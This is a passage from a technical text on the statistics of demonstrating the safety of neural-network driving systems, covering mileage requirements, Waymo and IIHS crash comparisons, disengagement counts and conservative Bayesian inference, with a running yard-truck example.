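Someone also has to decide which of the stored answers were wrong. Reviewing only the moments when the driver braked and the network reported a clear path takes little work, but it misses any object that the driver also overlooked. Suppose the records contain 50,000 short stretches in which the driver didn't brake and the network reported a clear path. If the team reviews 1,000 of them at random and finds no object in the way, then by the zero-failure rule up to 0.3% of the stretches, or 150, could still contain one. If the driver braked for 3,000 objects in the same period, those 150 missed objects would be nearly 5% of all demands.

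### The mileage problem

A low accident rate on the road is evidence that a network controls vehicles safely, but it is hard to demonstrate because fatal accidents are rare even for human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, which is 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive the following distance without a single death:

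$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A test that requires 275 million miles without a death would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A fleet could fail it even if its true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, because it would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. A test that allows one death requires about 435 million miles.

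Estimating the rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the human death rate would have to be involved in about 96 deaths to give an estimate within 20% of the true value. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

"Driving to Safety" (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers can't show by test-driving before release that self-driving cars have an acceptable death rate. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Driverless services have since driven far more miles carrying passengers, so much of the statistical evidence has arrived only after the public was exposed to the risk.

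### Driverless services in 2026

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published. The intervals are approximate and account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash counts.

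| Outcome of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injuries, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the expected number would fall to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%.

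Waymo's own researchers wrote the most recent peer-reviewed paper that the company cites for this method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the newer data on crashes with injuries, the percentage reduction is slightly larger for single-vehicle crashes than for crashes at intersections.

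| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's crashes but 17% of the expected human total, even though Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles. This doesn't require mileage data, so the study can include every company that files federal crash reports. However, a larger share of one crash type may only mean that the other types have become rarer.

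The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is based on only 64 crashes, and the 95% interval for the reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 60% to 76%.

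IIHS had to decide which crashes to count, because people leave around half of all crashes unreported, while federal rules until 2025 required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers read the crash reports and judged that a person would probably have told the police about only 22% of the 736 qualifying crashes across all companies. They counted any crash with a deployed airbag, for example, but not one where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Other researchers might draw the line elsewhere. But at the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes. For Waymo's rate to match that, the researchers would have had to overlook about 139 of its crashes, more than twice as many as they counted for Waymo.

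The results vary more between cities. IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the busier parts of the city. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

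The IIHS analysis is independent, but both the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo. Insurance claims offer another check because they don't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study it took part in with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

Some critics object that the benchmark includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and that a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver in other research, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

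Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS wants better federal data. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind its comparison, says that coding crash descriptions by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Why injuries can be compared before deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of the RAND requirement.

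Kalra and Paddock use a US figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. A fleet therefore needs about 125 million miles to estimate an injury rate at this level to within 20%, compared with 8.8 billion for the death rate. Large differences also take fewer miles to detect than small ones, and Waymo's reductions are large.

Additional human driving data adds little precision to the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. In an earlier period, Waymo vehicles had 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. Once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, the interval for the estimated reduction in crashes hardly changes, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 Waymo crashes.

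A low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate. Suppose a defect causes one fatal crash every 50 million miles. That rate alone is nearly twice the national death rate, but over 271.3 million miles the defect would add only five or six crashes to the 183 injury crashes, which is well within chance variation.

The count of serious crashes is more informative because it includes fatal crashes. There were only three serious crashes, so the rate of fatal crashes is at most about 2.9 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. This limit is still well above the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, although a fatal crash can kill more than one person and the national figure includes very different roads. The count of three could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of the serious category if it can't obtain the police report before publication.

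### Why fewer takeovers don't establish safety

Companies with few driverless miles may instead cite disengagements, when control passes from the vehicle to its human driver. Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend within months. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used past disengagements to predict future ones, with models designed for software that fails less often as its developers fix it. They consider such predictions valuable for planning but reject them as a basis for safety claims.

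Invented figures for a supervised trial of the yard truck show one reason.

| Reason for takeover | First 5,000 demands | Next 5,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| Truck stops for a shadow or puddle | 190 | 28 |
| Network misses a person or object | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

The total falls by 80% because the engineers have fixed the most common problem, which was only a nuisance, but the number of dangerous misses stays the same.

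The takeover count can also fall without any change to the network. The team may choose easier routes or tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Drivers may also become less alert. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars tires drivers and that many trust these systems too much. The driver of a truck that almost always brakes correctly faces the same problem. The count doesn't include takeovers that the driver should have made but didn't.

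Extrapolation adds another difficulty. If a fleet has one disengagement every 10,000 miles and the rate halves each year, it will take about 13 years to reach one every 100 million miles. Nobody can check today whether the trend will last that long. Even if it does, not every disengagement would have led to a crash, and the proportion that would have may change along the way.

Individual takeovers are more useful than the total because developers can reconstruct each one to judge whether the vehicle would have crashed if the driver had not intervened. The resulting number of likely crashes is closer to what a safety case needs, but its accuracy depends on how well the reconstruction predicts the behaviour of the vehicle and of everyone around it.

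### A defect that service revealed

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to its recall report, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic when it should have kept the car where it was.

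Testers could have staged this crash with a dummy, but only if someone had thought of it first. Shadow mode couldn't have revealed the defect, because the harm came from what the taxi did after the collision. Cruise estimated that, before the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A one-million-mile trial would therefore have had a 1% to 10% chance of encountering one.

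One incident is too little data to estimate a failure rate precisely, as the width of Cruise's estimate shows. But it does reveal a cause, which engineers can correct and assessors can look for in other vehicles.

A low collision rate may also be weak evidence about the network. If the yard truck operates for months without hitting anyone, the emergency stop may be the reason. Based on the figures from the first table for the yard, it prevents a collision in about 88% of the cases where the network misses something. The team should therefore log every time the emergency stop brakes after the network has reported a clear path. About 3,400 demands without such an event would support the owner's claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. At 40 demands a day, that would take 85 days. But the emergency stop catches only 70% of the crouching people the network misses, so the log is least reliable for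 them.

### CUBICS: counting successes and failures by situation

A log like this gives one failure rate for all conditions, so it has the same weakness as an overall test score. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping separate records for a single component, using data from shadow mode or operation with safeguards.

The method first divides the operational design domain into situations. Two options for rain, two for wind and two for the time of day give eight. It then counts the successes $r_i$ and failures $s_i$ in each situation $i$ and estimates the success rate $E_i$ and the remaining uncertainty $u_i$:

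$$E_i = \frac{r_i + 1}{r_i + s_i + 2}, \qquad u_i = \frac{2}{r_i + s_i + 2}.$$

Without any data, the success rate starts at 50% and the uncertainty at 1. (The formulas come from subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs and their uncertainty.)

The situation is sometimes uncertain. If the sensors give an 80% probability of rain and the network misses an object, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. It then combines the results for all situations, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

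Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates. After 5,000 observations, the estimates were close to the true rates but were less certain for the rarer situations. They then trained an object detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and applied the method to its results on the 10,000 validation images. The table shows how often the detector found people.

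| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The poor result in fog doesn't show in the pooled rate. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting more data in fog or not using the detector there. The fog data include only 22 people, so the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 8% to 45%, but even the upper end is far below the pooled rate. The evidence is weaker if most of these people appear in the same two or three images.

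Recombining all the situations gives 65.3%, the same as pooling, because the weights are the proportions in the dataset itself. The uncertainty is about 21 times higher than for the pooled rate, and between 15 and 25 times higher for the other kinds of object reported. The separate records are more useful when the detector moves to a place with different weather. If 50% of the people there appeared on clear days, 30% on rainy nights and 20% in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected detection rate would be about 55%.

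The method relies on assigning observations to the right situation. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving some clear-day results into other situations, and concluded that such mistakes mainly make the situations look more alike and do not lead to overconfidence. But their formulas suggest a more serious problem for rare situations. If only 1% of the clear-day results end up in the record for fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate there rises from 25% to about 51%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. If 10% do, the estimate rises to 63% and the uncertainty falls below 0.005.

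Splitting an observation between situations can also distort the estimates. Suppose it rains half the time, the network misses 10% of objects in rain and none in dry weather, and the sensors always give the true condition a probability of 80%. A fifth of the failures in rain are then counted under dry weather. The estimates settle at 8% for rain and 2% for dry weather, and more data won't correct them.

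The number of situations also affects the result. If the yard truck handles 14,600 demands in a year without a miss, and the team treats them all as one situation, the formula gives an estimated miss rate of about 0.007%. If the team divides the same demands equally among the 729 combinations of scene features from the testing example, each combination has about 20 demands and an estimated miss rate of about 4.5%, so the weighted total is also about 4.5%. This estimate is more than 600 times higher only because every situation starts with an assumed success rate of 50%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for situations with little data depend heavily on such starting assumptions, and suggest grouping situations or modelling how the features combine.

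They also note that the method counts every miss equally, whether the person was close and in full view or far away and mostly hidden. It gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a network whose performance has declined may look better than it is.

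## Combining prior evidence with operating experience: conservative Bayesian inference

The yard truck's team has proofs and development records before the truck starts work, but under the zero-failure rule they still need 2,995 failure-free demands, however strong that evidence is. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can use both the earlier evidence and the demands. The assessor starts with a prior, which divides 100% of their belief among the possible values of the pfd. They then use Bayes' theorem to multiply the belief in each value by the chance that a network with that pfd would produce the observed record, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For $n$ failure-free demands and a pfd of $x$, this chance is $(1-x)^n$, which is higher for lower $x$, so belief moves towards lower values.

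### One belief, three answers

Nobody has enough evidence for a complete prior. After reading the truck's records, an assessor might be able to justify the statement "I am 50% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000". But applying Bayes' theorem also requires specifying how the other 50% is spread over higher values, and the records don't determine that. The table shows three priors consistent with the assessor's statement.

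| Where the other 50% of belief lies | Confidence in 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 failure-free demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 | 99.96% | 18 |
| Evenly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 | 91% | About 1,500 |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 3,270 |

(The first two priors spread the favourable half evenly between 0 and 1 in 10,000. The third puts it all at 1 in 10,000.)

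Under the first prior, a bad network is almost always a very bad one, even though the prior looks neutral. About half of its unfavourable belief is on networks that miss more than half of all demands, and 18 demands without a miss are enough to rule those out. Only 0.05% of the total belief is on miss rates between 1 and 2 in 1,000, at which a network would pass 18 demands at least 96% of the time. Data from a truck that failed often would soon outweigh such assumptions, but when there are few or no failures, the assumptions can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against using standard priors, such as the uniform one, for safety-critical networks.

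### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports. In the simplest form, this is a single statement that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $\theta$. The assessor then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with this statement would give after the observed demands.

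Finding this prior takes three steps. Suppose the owner wants to claim a pfd of at most $p$, which is higher than $\epsilon$.

1. The share $\theta$ lies somewhere between 0 and $\epsilon$. A perfect record is least likely at $\epsilon$ itself, so putting the whole share there gives the claim the least support.
2. Any belief between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would support the claim, so the least favourable prior has none there. The remaining share, $1-\theta$, lies above $p$.
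3. Among the values above $p$, those closest to $p$ are the most likely to produce a perfect record. The remaining share therefore goes just above $p$.

This leaves a prior with only two points, a network that just meets the engineers' goal and one that just misses the owner's limit. After $n$ demands without failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

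Solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free demands needed:

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}}.$$

The two-point prior is one that the evidence can't exclude, and no other prior that fits the statement gives a lower result. Using it doesn't require the assessor to believe that only two values are possible.

For the truck, $\epsilon$ is 10⁻⁴, $p$ is 10⁻³ and $c$ is 95%.

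| Prior confidence $\theta$ that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands needed | Days at 40 demands a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 143 |

CBI therefore needs fewer demands than the zero-failure rule only if $\theta$ is above about 0.56. The two numbers mean different things, but an owner deciding when to start using the truck will compare them.

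The unstated assumptions in an ordinary prior can reduce the number of failure-free demands required by a factor of ten. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many failure-free demands would justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. With a uniform prior, the number is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), and used CBI to find the worst prior that fits them. The number rose to 46,861.

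### Road miles, and a limit on what they can support

In their 2020 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the human death rate in the RAND report. Their engineering goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets this goal, a fleet needs to drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which ignores prior evidence, is between the two.

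The low figure depends on a very strong belief. Someone who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only a little more evidence to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from a simple safety subsystem without learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The truck's emergency stop plays this role, but evidence about it supports a claim about the whole truck and doesn't raise $\theta$ for the network.

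The fleet can't support a claim better than $\epsilon$, however far it drives. The assessor has said that the pfd is probably no higher than 1 in 10,000, but not how far below that it might be. The favourable share of the prior may all lie at exactly 1 in 10,000, and no amount of data can shift belief to a value that the prior gave no probability. For the same reason, claims only slightly weaker than $\epsilon$ need many failure-free demands. With $\theta$ at 0.9, the truck needs about 7,470 for a claim of 2 in 10,000, half as many as the zero-failure rule requires. For a claim of 1.1 in 10,000 it needs about 74,700, almost three times as many as the rule requires. An assessor with evidence for a second statement, such as 30% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 1 in 100,000, could add it to support stronger claims.

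### The cost of one failure

Suppose the truck's network misses one person. If the assessor has made only the one statement about $\epsilon$, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there, because the statement allows the favourable share of the prior to sit entirely at a pfd of zero, and a perfect network can't have produced the miss. To avoid this, the assessor has to add a floor, the lowest pfd that is realistic for this kind of system. The least favourable prior then puts the favourable share at the floor, where a miss is least likely.

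With $\theta$ at 0.9, the total number of demands for the truck depends heavily on this floor.

| Lowest pfd considered possible | Demands needed, including one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 5,400 |
| 1 in a million | About 7,660 |
| 1 in a billion | About 14,600 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

Without the failure, 830 demands would have been enough whatever the floor. A higher floor makes recovery easier because it excludes the nearly perfect networks that would almost never have failed. A more pessimistic view of the technology therefore helps the owner, because it makes the failure less surprising.

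For road deaths, Zhao and colleagues set the floor on the death rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for catastrophes such as a tyre bursting on a motorway. By their formula, one death would raise the distance the fleet must drive from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹², which seems no less defensible, the distance would be about 920 million miles. A regulator who sees the 1.56 billion figure in a safety case should ask what the distance would be with the higher floor.

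There is evidence for a floor, at least for neural networks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets that found persistent errors. Such results make a very low floor hard to defend for a camera detector if the task and conditions are similar.

### Worst case for one purpose, optimistic for another

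An owner might want to know the truck's expected pfd instead of the confidence that it is below a limit. This changes the worst-case prior for the same statement of 90% confidence in 1 in 10,000. When the question is about the limit, all values above it are equally bad, so the worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% just above the limit, where the network is most likely to pass the test without failure. For the expected pfd, a worse network is less likely to pass but adds more to the average. After 100 demands without failure, the worst place for that 10% is around 1 in 100.

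Using the wrong prior changes the results substantially. After 100 failure-free demands, the prior from the two-point formula gives an expected pfd of 1.8 in 10,000, while the true worst case is 4.9 in 10,000. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A team that checked the owner's claim using the prior for the expected pfd would report 96% confidence and stop testing, when the true worst-case confidence is 91% and the team still needs 730 more demands.

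Zhao and colleagues show the same effect for road miles and conclude that no prior is conservative for every purpose. A safety case should therefore state which quantity the team bounded, because a reviewer can't accept the claim that a prior is conservative without knowing that quantity.

### A retrained network or a new city

CBI assumes that the network and its surroundings stay the same. If the team retrains the network, or the owner moves the truck to another yard, the old record is evidence about a different pfd. Discarding that record wastes evidence, but adding it to the new one assumes the change did not increase the pfd.

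Zhao and colleagues introduce a second judgement, $\phi$, the confidence that the new pfd is no higher than the old one. In their example, a fleet drives 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. The assessor still has 90% confidence that the fleet met the engineering goal in the old city. The worst-case prior now has three points, shown here for $\phi = 0.8$.

| Old city | New city | Share of belief | Share when $\phi = 0.8$ |
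|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | $\theta + \phi - 1$ | 70% |
| Just misses the limit | Just misses the limit | $1 - \theta$ | 10% |
| Nearly perfect | Just misses the limit | $1 - \phi$ | 20% |

Driving in the old city gradually rules out the second case. Only driving in the new city can rule out the third, in which the cars are superb in the old city but not good enough in the new one. The next table gives the number of miles needed in the new city for 95% confidence that the fleet is as safe there as human drivers. The last column uses the same beliefs but leaves out the miles driven in the old city.

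| Confidence $\phi$ that the new city is no worse | Confidence on arrival | New miles needed | New miles needed without the old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 94% | About 19 million | 79 million |
| 0.8 | 74% | About 177 million | 194 million |

(Zhao and colleagues give the 177 million as "around 170 million".)

The last row seems paradoxical. The fleet needed only 69 million miles in the first city, where it started with no record. It needs more than twice as many in the second, even though its record so far is perfect and it will probably do no worse there. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't discard the old record and start again.

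Starting again with 69 million miles would require 90% confidence that the cars meet the goal in the new city, but the assessor has that confidence only about the old city. Combined with 80% confidence that the new city is no worse, this guarantees only 70% confidence for the new one. The old record reduces the requirement from 194 million miles to 177 million, but it can't make up for the weaker starting belief. If the assessor has separate grounds for 90% confidence in the new city, they should state them and include them in the calculation.

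Beyond a certain point, driving more miles without a death in the old city increases the number required in the new one. By the same formula, ten billion such miles would raise the requirement to about 258 million. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true". A car that only just meets the goal would probably have had a fatal crash by then, so the record begins to favour the third case, in which the car is nearly perfect in the old city only.

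The calculation for a retrained network is the same. Suppose the truck's old network handled 830 demands without a miss. If the team is 99% confident that retraining did no harm, the new version needs about 240 demands. At 80% confidence, it needs about 2,190. If the team instead repeats the verification and can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, it needs 830. Retraining can break cases that a network used to get right, so the team needs separate evidence for a high $\phi$, such as a comparison of both versions on the same random demands.

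In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) supply the missing belief by giving the new environment its own $\theta$. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in one city, with 80% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each season. They set $\phi$ at 0.9 because difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. By their calculation, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter can replace about 120 in summer, and the benefit of further winter driving diminishes.

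The exact figures need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper gives a worst-case confidence of 84.4% for 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones. For the same beliefs, the ordinary two-point formula gives 82.7%, and a prior that meets all the paper's conditions attains this lower value. The step from 14% and 9% to a $\phi$ of 0.9 is a judgement. Summer has less rain but more low evening sun, and a network might cope well with rain and badly with low sun.

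### Where the prior confidence comes from

A fair criticism of CBI is that it still relies on guesswork. The assessor no longer has to invent a whole prior, but the result still depends on $\theta$, and is most sensitive to it at the high values owners would most like to claim. Few people can tell 90% confidence from 94% by reading documents, yet raising $\theta$ from 0.90 to 0.94 reduces the truck's requirement from 830 demands to 214. At 0.95, it needs none.

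Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that met their goal in service, and then lowering it for doubts about the data. Suppose 18 of a supplier's last 20 detectors met their goal. The share is 90%, but with so few systems the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. With $\theta$ at 0.72, the truck needs about 2,200 demands instead of 830. The supplier would also need about 30,000 failure-free demands for each of the 18 detectors to show that it met a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Most kinds of network have no such record yet.

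For a network with few inputs, the bound from proved regions can supply both $\epsilon$ and $\theta$, but it is useless for the truck's camera network, which leaves expert judgement. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes interviews in which experts consider alternative scenarios of success and failure and say how surprised they would be by each, given the evidence. American nuclear risk assessments used similar formal methods for quantities without enough data. These methods are meant to make judgements transparent, repeatable and less biased, but Salako and Muhammad don't claim that the methods uncover a true value of $\theta$. If several values remain defensible, they recommend calculating the result for each. A truck owner who can't decide between $\theta$ values of 0.5 and 0.9 would plan for 3,270 demands. With any method, the experts must not count the same demands in both $\theta$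 and $n$.

Another reply is that confidence can be built in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new type of aircraft that may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime. Certification might involve about 1,000 test flights, far too few to predict failures over that many flights. But a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

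The truck's owner could do the same by starting with daytime work in one part of the yard. This limits the harm from a wrong $\theta$ but doesn't make $\theta$ more accurate. The first period still depends on $\theta$ the most, and the people in the yard bear the risk that it is too high.

The uniform prior that critics would use instead also involves a judgement, namely that the truck's pfd has a 0.1% chance of being below 1 in 1,000. Nobody who has seen the truck's records believes that, but nobody has to defend it because it is the software's default. With CBI, a reviewer can at least find the judgement, disagree with it and recalculate.

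### When demands are not independent

The two-point formula multiplies the chances of success on successive demands, which is correct only if the demands are independent. In their 2020 safety framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues wrote that this assumption was believed to have a negligible effect when failures are rare, but they asked for further study. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

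They use a model with two unknowns, the pfd $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda$ equals $x$, the demands are independent. If $\lambda$ is higher, successes and failures come in clusters. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is

$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, this equals $1-x$ for every $n$. A system that succeeds on the first demand then succeeds on all the others, so a long run of successes is no more informative than one. This case is extreme, but a milder version could arise in the yard if all the demands came in an easy season, or if the oracle repeatedly failed to detect the same kind of miss.

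Suppose the assessor has a small doubt $\delta$ that the truck's demands cluster. With $\theta$ still at 0.9, the worst case becomes

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta-\delta)(1-p)^n + \delta(1-p)}.$$

| Doubt $\delta$ about independence | Failure-free demands needed for 95% | Highest confidence the truck can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | Approaches 100% |
| 1% | About 1,010 | 98%, after about 4,400 demands |
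| 5% | No number is enough | 93%, after about 2,200 demands |

With a doubt of 1%, the confidence rises at first, then falls, and drops below 95% again after about 15,600 demands without a failure. A network with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 21% chance of completing that many demands without failing, compared with 99.9% for one with clustered failures and a pfd just above 1 in 1,000. Such a long run therefore begins to count as evidence that something is wrong with the test.

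*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to records with failures and gives a starker example. After 100,000 tests without failure, an assessor who assumes the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the pfd is below 4.7 in 100,000. An assessor with a 0.35% doubt about independence can be 99% confident only that it is below 1 in 10. A few early failures can help, because a failure among successes rules out perfect clustering, and confidence can then approach 100% as successes build up. A long run without failures also doesn't reduce confidence if the system may be entirely free of faults, but assessors can rarely claim this about an image classifier.

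Given these results, an assessor should at some point stop adding demands of the same kind and investigate the reasons for the doubt. For the truck, this could mean placing a dummy where the network is known to miss it and checking that the log records a failure, or spreading the counted demands over seasons and shifts. Such checks might reduce the doubt from 5% to 1%, which no number of further demands of the same kind could do.

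The amount of evidence needed after a failure also depends on whether the log records the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a classifier that can fail by a false alarm or a miss, and compares assessors who know which occurred with assessors who know only that something failed. Both need the same number of demands as long as there are no failures. In one example, a system fails once after about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct classifications. An assessor who knows the failure type, and has a separate floor for each type, then needs about $10^{13}$ further successes to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know the type.

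The shorter figure also comes from a worst-case prior, but that does not guarantee it is conservative, because CBI protects only against a badly chosen prior, given the assessor's data and statistical model. Salako and Muhammad point to a similar result by Popov, who compared two assessments of a self-driving vehicle. The assessment that applied CBI to the overall record was sometimes more optimistic than the one that accounted for the vehicle's separate operating modes.

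## How much each piece of evidence adds, and what happens when two pieces share a weakness

Conservative Bayesian inference combines an assessor's starting confidence with one record of demands. The yard truck's owner will also have proofs, audits and logs, and needs to know how much confidence each adds beyond what the others already justify.

Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. For evidence $E$ and a claim $C$, it is

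$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid C)}{\Pr(E \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The assessor updates the odds on the claim (confidence divided by doubt) by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) suggests judging evidence by measures such as the logarithm of this ratio, known as Good's measure.

For the truck, we can compare a network that meets the engineers' goal (a pfd of 1 in 10,000) with one at the owner's limit (1 in 1,000). The table compares the zero-failure test with a hypothetical audit of the development records, which good and bad networks pass almost equally often.

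| Evidence | Chance if the pfd is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if the pfd is 1 in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 demands without failure | 74% | 5% | 14.8 | 94% |
| Audit passed | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Audit failed | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |

Passing about 50 independent audits of this kind would provide as much evidence as the one test. Failing the audit is more informative than passing it, because bad networks fail twice as often as good ones. The audit is useful for finding problems but adds almost nothing to a safety case when it finds none.

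The ratio depends on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) assumed for the bad network. If that pfd is 2 in 1,000, the same test has a ratio of about 300. A cautious assessor calculates the ratio for a bad network with a pfd at the limit, as under the least favourable prior.

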